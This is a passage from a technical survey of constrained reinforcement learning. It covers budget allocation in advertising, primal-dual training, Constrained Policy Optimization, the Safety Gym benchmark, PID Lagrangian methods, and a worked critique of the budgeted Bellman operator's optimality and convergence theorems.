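Once the value curves exist, the advertiser can divide a total budget among customers by applying the greedy rule again, giving each further unit of money to the customer for whom it adds the most value. For 1,000 customers this took about 1.5 milliseconds per total budget, fast enough to plot value against budget and look for the best trade-off. When the customers started in 12 different states of the small model, the greedy division earned 8% to 13% more than an equal one. It is the best division that an advertiser can commit to at the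 outset. A policy that moved money between customers later could in principle do better, but computing the best one would require solving the joint MDP.

### Overspending and reallocation

The policy keeps to the budget only on average. In one simulation, Boutilier and Lu gave each of 1,000 customers in the small model a budget of 10. Spending per customer averaged 10.012, with a standard deviation of 15.24. It exceeded the budget for 32.7% of customers, and by at least 50% for 28.7%.

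Pooling the customers does not reliably keep spending within the global budget. In 30 trials with 1,000 customers, total spending exceeded the budget 13 times. Five of the overruns were larger than 3%, and the largest was 11.7%. These figures are roughly what the variation in individual spending implies. If customers behave independently, a standard deviation of 15.24 each gives a standard deviation of about 480 for the total, or 4.8% of a budget of 10,000. A policy whose expected spending equals the budget will exceed it in about half of all trials. With 100 times as many customers, the overruns would be just as frequent but about a tenth of the size, relative to the budget.

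*Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* addresses this gap by bounding the chance of a violation with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. The planner can then choose how much risk of overspending to tolerate.

Boutilier and Lu tried two other remedies. The simpler one holds each customer to the amount originally assigned, subtracting each expense and continuing with what is left. The other, dynamic reallocation, follows Meuleau and colleagues. At every step, the advertiser divides the remaining global budget among all customers according to their current states, takes one action for each and observes the results. The table gives each method's expected value in the small model, net of spending, when all 1,000 customers start in the same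 state.

| Global budget | Original BMDP policy | Dynamic reallocation | Fixed amount per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 8,579 | 4,106 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 11,019 | 4,429 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 15,658 | 5,270 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 17,942 | 6,329 |

Holding every customer to a fixed amount lost half to two-thirds of the value. The best plan spends little on many customers and a great deal on a few promising ones, so a fixed amount cuts short the spending on the promising ones. Dynamic reallocation stayed within the global budget in all 100 trials and lost almost no value. With the tightest budget, it earned slightly more than the original policy, apparently because it could move money from customers who had lost interest to better prospects.

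In the model with 451,582 states, reallocation again prevented overspending, but its value was 12% below that of the original policy with a global budget of 15 and 10% below with a budget of 25. Holding each customer to a fixed amount earned about as much as the original policy and rarely overspent, by at most 0.16% with the budget of 25. The original policy went over the global budget in 14 of 50 trials, once by 8.6%. The method that limited overspending with the least loss of value therefore differed between the two models, and an advertiser would have to simulate both methods to choose between them.

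Reallocation also does not strictly guarantee that spending stays within the budget. Boutilier and Lu note that a policy can still overrun slightly if it randomises between a cheap action and an expensive one. A planner can instead compute values for a strict limit, as Meuleau and colleagues did, but allowing some variation in spending can increase the expected value considerably.

### The obstacle to continuous states and recorded data

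The greedy step sorts the segments from every possible next state before it allocates any budget. Carrara and colleagues point out that this cannot work in a continuous state space, where no program can list every possible next state. The finished policy has the same limitation, because it stores a budget for each possible next state.

A designer can again fall back on a finite grid. McMahan (2025) does this in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a related method where the agent again chooses future budgets as part of its action. The result has an error guarantee, but the size of the grid remains a problem.

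The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, because they determine how much each addition contributes to expected spending. Without them, the agent can't check whether a plan fits the budget. In ordinary MDPs, Fitted-Q avoids needing these probabilities by averaging over recorded transitions. It can compute a target from a single record because the best action in the next state does not depend on what might have happened in other states.

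Boutilier and Lu's recursion divides one budget among the possible next states. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of 4 has a record of a customer who saw the ad and became indifferent. The right budget for that customer is now 4, but the advertiser can't tell this from the record. The right budget depends on how likely the customer was to become interested instead, and on how much value the money would have added in that case. Boutilier listed learning with an unknown model among the next steps.

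Later methods avoid the problem by giving up some of the freedom to tailor budgets. The operator that Carrara and colleagues introduced in 2019 hands the same budget to all next states. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, let the next budget differ between states, but compute it only for the state that the agent actually reaches:

β′ = V_c*(s′) + (β − Q_c*(s, a)) / γ

Here Q_c*(s, a) is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s, and V_c*(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. The agent can learn both from stored data, ignoring the reward. Each next state's budget is V_c*(s′) plus an equal share of whatever is left over. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, with exact values for both functions, the resulting policies meet the limit in expectation.

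The rule ignores where the leftover budget would add the most value. In the advertising example, the minimum cost is 0 for both kinds of customer, so an advertiser with a budget of 4 would assign 3 to each kind after showing the ad. The expected value would be at most 8.5, compared with 9 for the greedy allocation.

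## Deep reinforcement learning with a fixed threshold, 2005 to the present

The methods of the last two sections need a finite model with known transition probabilities. A walking robot has continuous joint angles, and a tax office doesn't know in advance how each debtor will react to a letter. For such problems, researchers first went back to a single threshold, chosen before training, and tried to learn a good policy from samples.

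### A feed tank and New York's tax debts

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, studied systems with error states, such as dangerously high pressure in a chemical plant. They defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and set a limit on it. This fits the constrained MDP framework because, if an error ends the run and costs 1, and nothing else has a cost, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of an error.

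Their algorithm learns a policy that maximises the weighted expected reward minus the risk. It then raises the weight, which favours reward over safety, until the risk exceeds the limit. They applied it to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the outflow had to stay near a target while the liquid level and concentrations stayed within set ranges. An earlier method for this task assumed linear dynamics and normally distributed random inputs. Their algorithm did not require these assumptions, but it was a heuristic with no general guarantee of convergence in continuous state spaces.

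A much larger application came from the New York State tax department, which collects over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that recommended an action for each debtor. The actions included letters, phone calls, field visits, warrants (legal claims on a debtor's assets) and levies (orders to a bank or other third party to hand over money). The law requires a warrant before a levy, so the value of a warrant depends partly on what the office can do later.

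The system learned in rounds, much like Fitted-Q. In each round, a regression on about a million records estimated the long-term value of every action for groups of similar debtors. A linear program then assigned actions to the groups to maximise total value within the available staff hours, and the values of those assignments were used to compute the next round's regression targets. The regression used linear models within each group, not neural networks. Because staff hours restrict what an office can do each day, Abe and colleagues applied the limits at every step instead of setting a budget on total discounted cost over the whole course of a case.

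They also compared including the limits in every round of learning with learning the values without limits and applying the limits only when assigning actions. On records of a charity's mailings, including the limits in every round increased the estimated reward by about 4% of what the historical policy earned.

The tax system went live in December 2009. In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) report that collections were $83 million, or 8.2%, higher in 2010 than in 2009. Collections usually grew by 2% to 4% a year, so they credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase. The department also issued 9% fewer warrants and served 3% fewer levies. This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other changes may explain part of the increase. But the department had been short of staff and worried about the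 economy, and had forecast growth of only 3% even with the new system.

### Primal-dual training

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is often a neural network whose weights, θ, determine the probability of each action. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the expected total reward, J_r, and moves the weights in the direction that increases J_r, given by the gradient ∇J_r.

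Primal-dual training extends this procedure to a constraint by learning the Lagrange multiplier λ along with the policy. If J_c is the policy's expected total cost, each iteration makes two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − β))

θ ← θ + η(∇J_r − λ∇J_c)

The first update raises the multiplier λ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the budget. The second changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, using the current value of λ. The step sizes α and η control how fast λ and the policy change, respectively.

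The car behind the truck is an example, with a budget of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the car makes one random choice before setting out. With probability q it overtakes at every opportunity, and otherwise it always follows. Its expected cost is then 2.09q and its expected reward is 4.57 + 3.34q. As before, the best q is 0.48 and the correct λ is 1.6. Training starts at q = 0.6 and λ = 0, with α = 1 and η = 0.05.

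| Step | q | Measured cost | λ after its update | q after its update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.72 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

In step 1, the cost is 0.25 over the budget, so λ rises from 0 to 0.25. The gradient is then 3.34 − 0.25 × 2.09 = 2.81. This still favors overtaking, so q rises by 0.05 × 2.81 = 0.14. Both λ and q rise again in the next two steps, but q rises by less each time because λ is larger.

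In step 4, λ passes 1.6 and q begins to fall. The cost stays over the budget until step 7, when λ has reached 3.15, about twice the correct value. The car therefore becomes more cautious, until q is only 0.12. By then λ is falling, but it also falls too far, and in step 14 the cost is over the budget again. In this example the swings never die out. The average cost over a full cycle is 1, as it should be, but a designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could get a policy with q anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8.

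### Constrained Policy Optimization

Swings like these matter most when the agent learns in the real world, where every policy it tries can do harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm that aims to keep each successive policy within the limit. Ideally, each update would choose the best policy that is close to the current one and within the limit. But finding a candidate's exact cost would require running it, which the designer wants to avoid if the candidate might be unsafe.

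Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the cost from data that the current policy, π_k, has already collected. The prediction uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s), which measures how much more an action would cost than the current policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The reward advantage A_r is defined in the same way. Each update solves a local problem:

maximise over π: E[A_r(s, a)]

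subject to: J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ β

and: average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

The averages use actions from the candidate policy π but states from the current policy. This makes the prediction slightly wrong, because a policy that acts differently also reaches different states. The error is small if the two policies are similar, and the last constraint keeps them similar. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and the policies within a distance of δ from the current one form the trust region.

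Suppose the car now overtakes with a probability of 20% each time it is blocked. Its expected cost is 0.94, and the predicted cost rises by 0.032 for each percentage point added to that probability. With a budget of 1, the update can raise the probability by just under two percentage points. The new policy overtakes about 22% of the time, and its true cost is 0.998.

A neural network has too many weights to solve the local problem exactly. CPO replaces the objective and the cost constraint with straight-line approximations, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

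maximise over θ: g·(θ − θ_k)

subject to: c + b·(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0

and: ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the budget (negative if it is under), and H describes the curvature of the KL divergence. With one cost constraint, an exact formula gives the solution to this problem, including the Lagrange multiplier, so CPO computes a new multiplier at every update, whereas primal-dual training carries λ over between iterations. Because the approximations can be wrong, CPO then shortens the step until the predicted cost and the KL divergence, both estimated from samples, are within their limits. If no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, CPO makes an update aimed only at reducing cost.

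Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy obtained by solving the original local problem satisfies

J_c(π_k+1) ≤ β + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. CPO can therefore exceed the budget, but only by a bounded amount, which shrinks with the trust region. The bound is often loose. For the car's update, with δ = 0.01, it guarantees a cost of at most 1.17, when the true cost is 0.998. The last term also grows quickly with the horizon. For the same ε, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 110 times as large. The proof doesn't cover the straight-line approximations or errors from limited samples either. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

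They tested CPO on simulated robots that earned rewards for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there. Primal-dual training used the same trust-region updates and usually met the limit eventually, but it overshot or undershot along the way. With a four-legged robot on the circle task, primal-dual training approximately met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and costs rose faster than λ could. A fixed penalty did even worse on the same task. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

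### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, a broader test reversed this ranking. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems for comparing constrained algorithms. It has three robots (a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) and three tasks (reaching a series of goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination has two constrained difficulty levels, for 18 environments in all. Every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile object, has a cost of 1. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

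Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the expected total cost of a 1,000-step episode, so the robot could be unsafe in 2.5% of steps on average. They tested five algorithms: the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost; a version of each with a learned λ; and CPO. They ran each algorithm three times in each environment, with different random seeds. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to plain PPO.

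| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with learned λ | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with learned λ | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either penalty-based method, but only by exceeding the cost limit. Its excess cost was 59% of PPO's, compared with 2% to 3% for the penalty-based methods. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so by their standard CPO did clearly worse than the penalty-based methods.

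Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than those in the 2017 tests. Their comparison also left out the learned safety margin, which had helped CPO adhere to the true limit in 2017. This omission may explain part of the difference, although CPO had come close to meeting the limit without the margin in the earlier tests. The team tuned each type of algorithm by hand and cautions that the scores do not represent the best each can do.

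The penalty-based methods did best with the simplest robot. On the point robot's tasks, TRPO with a learned λ earned 57% of PPO's reward with almost no excess cost. With Doggo, it earned 5%, and PPO with a learned λ earned nothing. CPO earned 55% with Doggo, but its excess cost was higher than plain PPO's. Doggo could learn to walk without the constraint, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

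### Damping the swings in λ

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that an average cost rate can hide instability. A run with large swings can have the same average as a steady one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that ordinary primal-dual training produced swings or slow-settling overshoots in most Safety Gym environments. They explain this behavior with control theory, the study of how to keep a measured quantity near a target.

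λ is α times the running total of all past differences between cost and budget, except that it can't go below zero. Engineers call this integral control. Its weakness is that it responds to past differences. In the car example, the cost had been over budget for six steps in a row, so λ was still above 3 when the cost came back within budget. λ peaks at about the time the cost falls back to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaks.

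When both step sizes are small, the updates behave like a weight on a spring. The budget is the resting point, and friction, if there is any, comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions. In the car example, both are straight lines in q, so there is no friction and the swings continue. To add some, Stooke and colleagues use the formula

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × d)

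where e = J_c − β is the current excess, which is also included in the sum, and d is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The three terms are proportional, integral and derivative control, or PID for short. The proportional term reacts to the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit, so it adds friction without moving the resting point. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit. With K_P = K_D = 0, the method is ordinary primal-dual training.

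For the car, keeping K_I = 1 and setting K_P = 2 is enough. The cost peaks at 1.44 instead of 1.74 and stays within 7% of the budget from step 7 on.

Proportional control also worked in Safety Gym, where it damped the swings at four cost limits on a difficult button-pressing task with Doggo while keeping rewards high. A larger step size for λ could also remove the swings, but it lowered reward because measured costs are noisy and λ then jumped between extremes. Stooke and colleagues compared a wide range of step sizes in four environments, and in all four, proportional control reduced the total violation during training across most of that range. In a further test, the derivative term removed overshoot.

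PID control still needs tuning. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by 10, the correct λ is also 10 times as large, and the same PID settings adjust λ too slowly. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. In a test with the point robot, training then went nearly the same way with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

A later comparison was less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) presents a method for limits that must hold in every run, which a later section covers. It compares this method with PID control and with TRPO using an ordinary learned λ, and finds no significant difference between the latter two, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car had to reach a goal, both earned the same average reward. PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 compared with 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile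 of cost (83 compared with 64). A limit on average cost does not directly restrict rare, high-cost episodes.

### Convergence and the need for data

Stooke and colleagues note that existing convergence proofs for primal-dual training rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy. The policy then has time to adapt to each value of λ, but it may break the limit many times before λ is high enough. Changing λ slowly wouldn't solve the car's problem either, because a policy that adapts fully to each value switches between always and never overtaking whenever λ crosses 1.6.

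Training these agents takes a lot of data. Ray and colleagues trained each point and car agent for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and each Doggo agent for 100 million steps. They also point out that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh data must keep collecting unsafe experiences to keep learning about them. They suggest that agents that store past experience or learn a model of their environment could do better.

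*GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym into a larger platform for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's local estimates and trust region. Vignola and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that staying within the limit during training remains a problem.

### A new threshold means a new training run

In all these deep-learning methods, the threshold affects only the training updates. Primal-dual training uses it to adjust λ, and CPO uses it in the local constraint. Changing β or λ after training has no effect on the network. Carrara and colleagues call this a major limitation of the constrained framework.

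New York's tax system was somewhat more flexible because it took current staff hours as an input whenever it assigned actions, so a manager could change the hours without retraining the system. But the long-term values it used to assign actions still reflected the limits used in training, and could be wrong if staffing changed substantially.

Stooke and colleagues had to run training separately for each of the four cost limits they tested. At the 100 million steps that Ray and colleagues used for Doggo, four limits would take 400 million steps, and the operator would still have no policy for a limit in between. Starting from an existing policy might shorten the next run. Ray and colleagues proposed studying how quickly an agent trained under one set of safety requirements could adapt to another. But the agent would still need new data, and if the new limit were stricter, the agent would exceed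 it at first.

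## The budgeted Bellman operator for continuous states, 2019

Boutilier and Lu's method solved a problem for every budget, but it required a finite model with known transition probabilities. Deep-learning methods required neither, but they trained each policy for a single budget. Nicolas Carrara and colleagues aimed to remove both limitations with a new Bellman operator, in which the agent chooses its own budget for the next step. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Leurent, 2020) restates the theory and credits Carrara with the algorithm and Leurent with most of the theoretical analysis.

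The new operator suits continuous states and recorded data, but it loses some reward in certain problems, and repeated updates may not converge.

### The budget as part of the state and the action

The agent follows a budgeted policy. Its input is the augmented state (s, β), which pairs the ordinary state with the current budget. Its output is an augmented action (a, β_a), which pairs an ordinary action with a budget for the next step. The transition probabilities become:

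P((s′, β′) | (s, β), (a, β_a)) = P(s′ | s, a) if β′ = β_a, and 0 otherwise

For example, a car with a budget of 1 that is blocked behind a truck might choose "overtake, next budget 0". The next augmented state is "clear, 0" with probability 80% and "blocked, 0" with probability 20%.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Carrara and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked why this rule counts as "dynamics" when the agent chooses the next budget. The budget involves no chance, but treating it as part of the state turns the problem into an MDP with larger states and actions, so most of the usual definitions still apply.

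The formula doesn't subtract the cost of an action from the budget. The transition probabilities allow a car with a budget of 1 to overtake and set its next budget to 50. Only the definition of the best policy limits the cost.

Each step produces a pair of numbers, the reward and the cost:

R(s, a) = (R_r(s, a), R_c(s, a))

The value functions also come in pairs. V_r and V_c are a policy's expected total discounted reward and cost from an augmented state, and Q_r and Q_c are the same totals after a given augmented action in that state.

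Evaluating a fixed budgeted policy is no harder than evaluating a policy in an ordinary MDP. The policy determines the probability of every later action, so each update only averages and discounts the reward and cost components. Carrara and colleagues show that this update is a contraction with factor γ, so repeating it converges to the policy's true reward and cost. Difficulties arise when the agent has to find the best policy.

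### What counts as the best policy

Carrara and colleagues define the best policy from an augmented state (s, β) in three steps:

1. Keep only the admissible policies, those with V_c(s, β) ≤ β.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest V_r(s, β).
3. If several remain, choose one with the lowest V_c(s, β).

They leave out budgets that no policy can meet.

The budget is an upper limit that the agent doesn't have to reach, and the third step keeps the agent from incurring costs that bring no extra reward. For example, if driving in the oncoming lane of an empty road had a cost but brought no extra reward, the first two steps would still allow it whenever the budget was large enough.

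A reviewer asked why the order couldn't be reversed, with the lowest cost first and the highest reward second. In the car example, the agent would then never overtake, whatever its budget, so the human operator would lose control over the trade-off.

Another reviewer asked how anyone could enforce a specific budget if the policy picks a new one at every step. The operator sets β at the start, and the first step of the definition limits the expected cost of the whole run to β, including costs incurred under later budgets. Those later budgets guide the policy's behavior. If the blocked car chose "overtake, next budget 50" and then overtook freely, its expected cost would be 2.09, so that plan is not admissible with a budget of 1.

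### The operator and its greedy problem

The ordinary Bellman operator adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in each next state. The budgeted version has the same form:

TQ(s, a, β_a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_Q(s′, β_a)

Q and V_Q are now pairs of reward and cost. The current budget β affects only the agent's choice of a and β_a. Once the agent has made that choice, β affects neither the immediate reward and cost nor what happens afterwards, so it does not appear in the formula.

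V_Q(s, β) is the pair of values that the agent gets by acting greedily in state s with budget β, according to the current estimate Q. In an ordinary MDP, acting greedily means taking the action with the largest Q-value. Here it means choosing a probability distribution ρ over all the augmented actions:

maximise over ρ: E[Q_r(s, a, β_a)]

subject to: E[Q_c(s, a, β_a)] ≤ β

and, among the solutions: minimise E[Q_c(s, a, β_a)]

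For the blocked car with γ = 0.9, the final Q-values of three augmented actions are:

| Action now | Next budget | Q_r | Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 4.57 | 0 |
| Overtake | 0 | 6.17 | 1 |
| Overtake | 2.09 | 7.91 | 2.09 |

With a budget of 0.5, the car can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two rows, for an expected reward of 5.37 at a cost of 0.5. With a budget of 1, it can take the second row, overtaking now and never again. That earns as much as the random policy from the linear program, which overtook 22% of the time. The car doesn't need to randomise here because the budget serves as a memory, and the policy stops overtaking once the budget drops to 0.

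The agent has to solve this small optimisation problem for every state and budget that an update uses. Carrara and colleagues present this as the main complication of the budgeted setting, and the next section describes their fast geometric method for solving the problem.

Boutilier and Lu's agent chooses a separate budget for each next state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. With the new operator, the agent chooses a single budget, β_a, for all next states.

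The sum over s′ is then an ordinary average. The program can compute V_Q(s′, β_a) for one next state without knowing the other possible next states or their probabilities. A single recorded transition is therefore enough to compute one sample, and with enough samples, regression can estimate the average, as in Fitted-Q.

### What one shared budget gives up

In their first theorem, Carrara and colleagues state that the optimal Q-function, Q*, is a fixed point of the operator, meaning Q* = TQ*. They also state that the greedy policy for Q* is optimal from every augmented state at once, so a program that found Q* would have the best policy for every budget.

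Both results depend on moving the maximisation inside the sum over next states, so that each next state has a separate problem. The proof in a 2019 preprint by Carrara and colleagues takes this step, which is harmless in an ordinary MDP. But a limit on average cost connects these problems, as Haviv's example showed. The proof removes this connection by requiring the policy to respect the shared budget again in every next state.

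A small example shows how much this requirement can reduce the reward. From the start state, the agent moves to state x or state y with equal probability. Each state has a safe action, with no reward and no cost, and a risky action with a cost of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 10 at x and 1 at y. The run ends after either action. There is no discounting, and the budget is 1/2.

| Next budgets | Expected reward at x | Expected reward at y | Expected cost overall | Expected reward overall |
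|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at x, 0 at y | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 at both | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Boutilier and Lu's recursion finds the first plan, which saves the whole budget for the state where risk brings the most reward. An agent with one shared budget can do no better than the second plan. Randomising doesn't help, because the agent draws the next budget before it knows whether it will reach x or y. If it chooses between next budgets of 0 and 1 by coin toss, it still earns 2.75. Leaving out the discount factor doesn't cause the loss either, since with γ = 0.9, separate budgets earn 4.55 and a shared one earns 2.75.

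The three-step definition gives 5, not 2.75, because it limits the expected cost only at the augmented state where the agent starts. Consider a policy that receives a budget of 1/2 in both next states, but always takes the risky action at x and never at y. Its expected cost from the start is 1/2, so it is admissible there, even though its expected cost at x is twice its budget. The operator excludes this policy because the greedy problem applies the limit again at x.

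Taken literally, the theorem therefore doesn't hold for the definition that precedes it. No single policy can be optimal from every augmented state, either. Starting at x with a budget of 1/2, the best policy takes the risky action half the time, but the plan that earns 5 from the original starting point always takes the risky action at x. The theorem does describe a narrower problem, in which a policy must also stay within its budget in every augmented state it reaches later.

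Some designers might prefer the narrower problem, because under Boutilier and Lu's plan an agent that reaches x has an expected cost of 1, twice the original budget. That may be acceptable in advertising, but less so if the cost is a danger to whoever is at x. However, the narrower rule doesn't prevent such differences entirely, since the agent can still randomise between a large next budget and a small one.

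The size of the loss depends on the problem. The car example has no loss because every point on its curve of reward against cost is a mixture of always following and always overtaking, and a single next budget is enough to select either one. A shared budget loses reward when some next states yield less reward from it than others and the policy still uses it there.

Even a tiny gain in reward can cause such spending. Suppose the risky action at y gives no reward. It then ties with the safe action, the tie-breaking rule chooses the safe one, and the agent spends nothing at y, whatever its budget there. The agent can set the shared budget to 1 and earn the full reward of 5. But if the risky action at y gives a reward of 0.01, the greedy policy spends as much as it can there, and the best expected reward falls to about 2.5.

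With more next states, the loss can be greater. Suppose there are ten, all equally likely, and the risky action gives a reward of 10 in one of them and 0.01 in the rest. With an overall budget of 0.1, setting a separate budget for each state gives an expected reward of 1, while a shared budget gives about 0.1.

Brahmanage and Kumar's 2026 rule doesn't help in the example with x and y, because it too gives each state a budget of 1/2. Passing on a penalty per unit of cost instead of a budget would work better. At any penalty between 1 and 10, the risky action is worthwhile at x but not at y, so the agent would earn 5. But if two actions tied at the chosen penalty, the penalty would again not determine how to mix them.

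Carrara and colleagues do not mention this loss when they compare their method with Boutilier and Lu's. None of the three published reviews mentions it either. Leurent's thesis keeps the same definition and the same single next budget.

### Why repeated updates may not converge

To find Q*, Carrara and colleagues propose budgeted value iteration, which starts from a guess of zero and applies T repeatedly. This always works in an ordinary MDP because the ordinary Bellman operator is a contraction. Their second theorem shows that the budgeted operator is never a contraction when the problem has at least two actions.

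The proof compares two Q-functions that are almost the same. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.01 between them, they are:

| | Cautious action: reward, cost | Bold action: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| First Q-function | 0, 0 | 1.11, 0.01 |
| Second Q-function | 0, 0.01 | 1.11, 0.02 |

Let the next budget be 0.01. Under the first function, this is just enough for the bold action, so the value of the next state is a reward of 1.11 at a cost of 0.01. Under the second, it is enough only for the cautious action, which gives a reward of 0 at the same cost. After discounting, the updated rewards differ by 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, so a single update has turned a gap of 0.01 into a gap of about 1. If the initial gap were 0.001, the update would multiply it by about 1,000, so no fixed factor bounds the growth.

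This happens because the limit applies to estimated costs. In an ordinary MDP, two Q-functions may rank the actions differently, but the set of allowed actions is the same for both. Here, a small error in an estimated cost can put an action over the budget and remove it from the set. Boutilier and Lu's recursion avoids this problem because its constraint contains only known costs, known probabilities and budgets. The set of allowed plans is therefore the same for any two value estimates, and the usual proof of contraction works.

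Because T isn't a contraction, Carrara and colleagues can't guarantee that the updates converge or that T has only one fixed point. The updates may still converge from a particular starting guess, so their theorem doesn't prove that budgeted value iteration ever fails. A modified version of the example with x and y shows that it can fail.

Let γ = 0.5 and let the starting budget be 1/4. State x is unchanged. At y, the risky action still costs 1 but gives no immediate reward. It leads to an endless series of rewards that alternate between 1 and −2. Their discounted sum is 1 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 + ⋯ = 0, so the risky action at y has no real advantage.

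Value iteration has a finite horizon, which grows by one step with each update. When the horizon includes an odd number of these rewards, the risky action at y looks slightly better than the safe one, and the policy uses the shared budget at y. When it includes an even number, the two actions tie, the policy uses none of the budget at y, and x can have a larger budget. From the second update on, the estimated reward from the start is 2.5, 1.31, 2.5, 1.27, 2.5 and so on. The low values approach 1.25, but the estimates never converge.

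This failure requires an exact tie, which would be rare in practice. With a near-tie, the estimates would stop alternating once the updates covered a long enough horizon to distinguish the two actions. But this could take many updates, and estimation errors in learned values could make either action appear better.

### A condition for convergence

Carrara and colleagues' third theorem shows that the budgeted Bellman operator T is a contraction on a set of Q-functions in which reward changes slowly with cost. For any two augmented actions in the same state, the difference in Q_r must be at most L times the difference in Q_c, for some L below 1/γ − 1.

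The argument bounds how far apart two such functions can be after one update. Suppose they differ by at most d in both reward and cost. The difference in estimated reward adds at most d to the gap between the two greedy values. The difference in estimated cost shifts the curve of reward against cost sideways by up to d, and because the curve's slope is at most L, this changes the reward at a given budget by up to Ld. The total is at most (L + 1)d, or γ(L + 1)d after discounting, which is smaller than d exactly when L is below 1/γ − 1. The counterexample breaks this condition because its slope is 1.11/0.01 = 111.

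In the preprint, Carrara and colleagues offered this result only as a conjecture with a sketch of a proof. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the lack of a contraction "determines the legitimacy of the later proposed algorithms" and deserved more discussion. The published version states the result as a theorem, and the reviewer raised the paper's score, citing "the new theorem". In slides for a talk on the paper, Carrara and colleagues describe its assumptions as strong.

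The limit on the slope is low for typical discount factors. It is 1 for γ = 0.5, but 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. With no discounting, the limit is 0 and no slope satisfies it. In the car example, each unit of budget adds 1.6 to the reward, about 14 times the limit for γ = 0.9.

The slope depends on the units of reward, so for any γ below 1, rescaling the rewards can bring any finite slope within the numerical limit. For example, dividing all the rewards by 20 lowers the car's slope to 0.08, which meets the condition. Rescaling doesn't change the best policy or any greedy choice made during the updates, so if the updates converge in the new units, they also converge in the old ones.

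Changing units cannot help when two actions have the same cost but different rewards, because the slope between them is infinite. The condition requires actions of equal cost to have equal reward, which many ordinary problems violate. A car that stays in its own lane may have no cost at any speed, but receive more reward for driving faster. An exact solver would choose the faster speed. But with a budget of 0, a tiny overestimate of the faster action's cost would put it over budget, as in the counterexample.

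Convergence also requires the updates to stay within the set, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In the car example, the starting guess of zero is in the set. The first update assigns a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0 to following, and a reward of 0 and a cost of 1 to overtaking. The slope between them is 0.2, already above 0.11.

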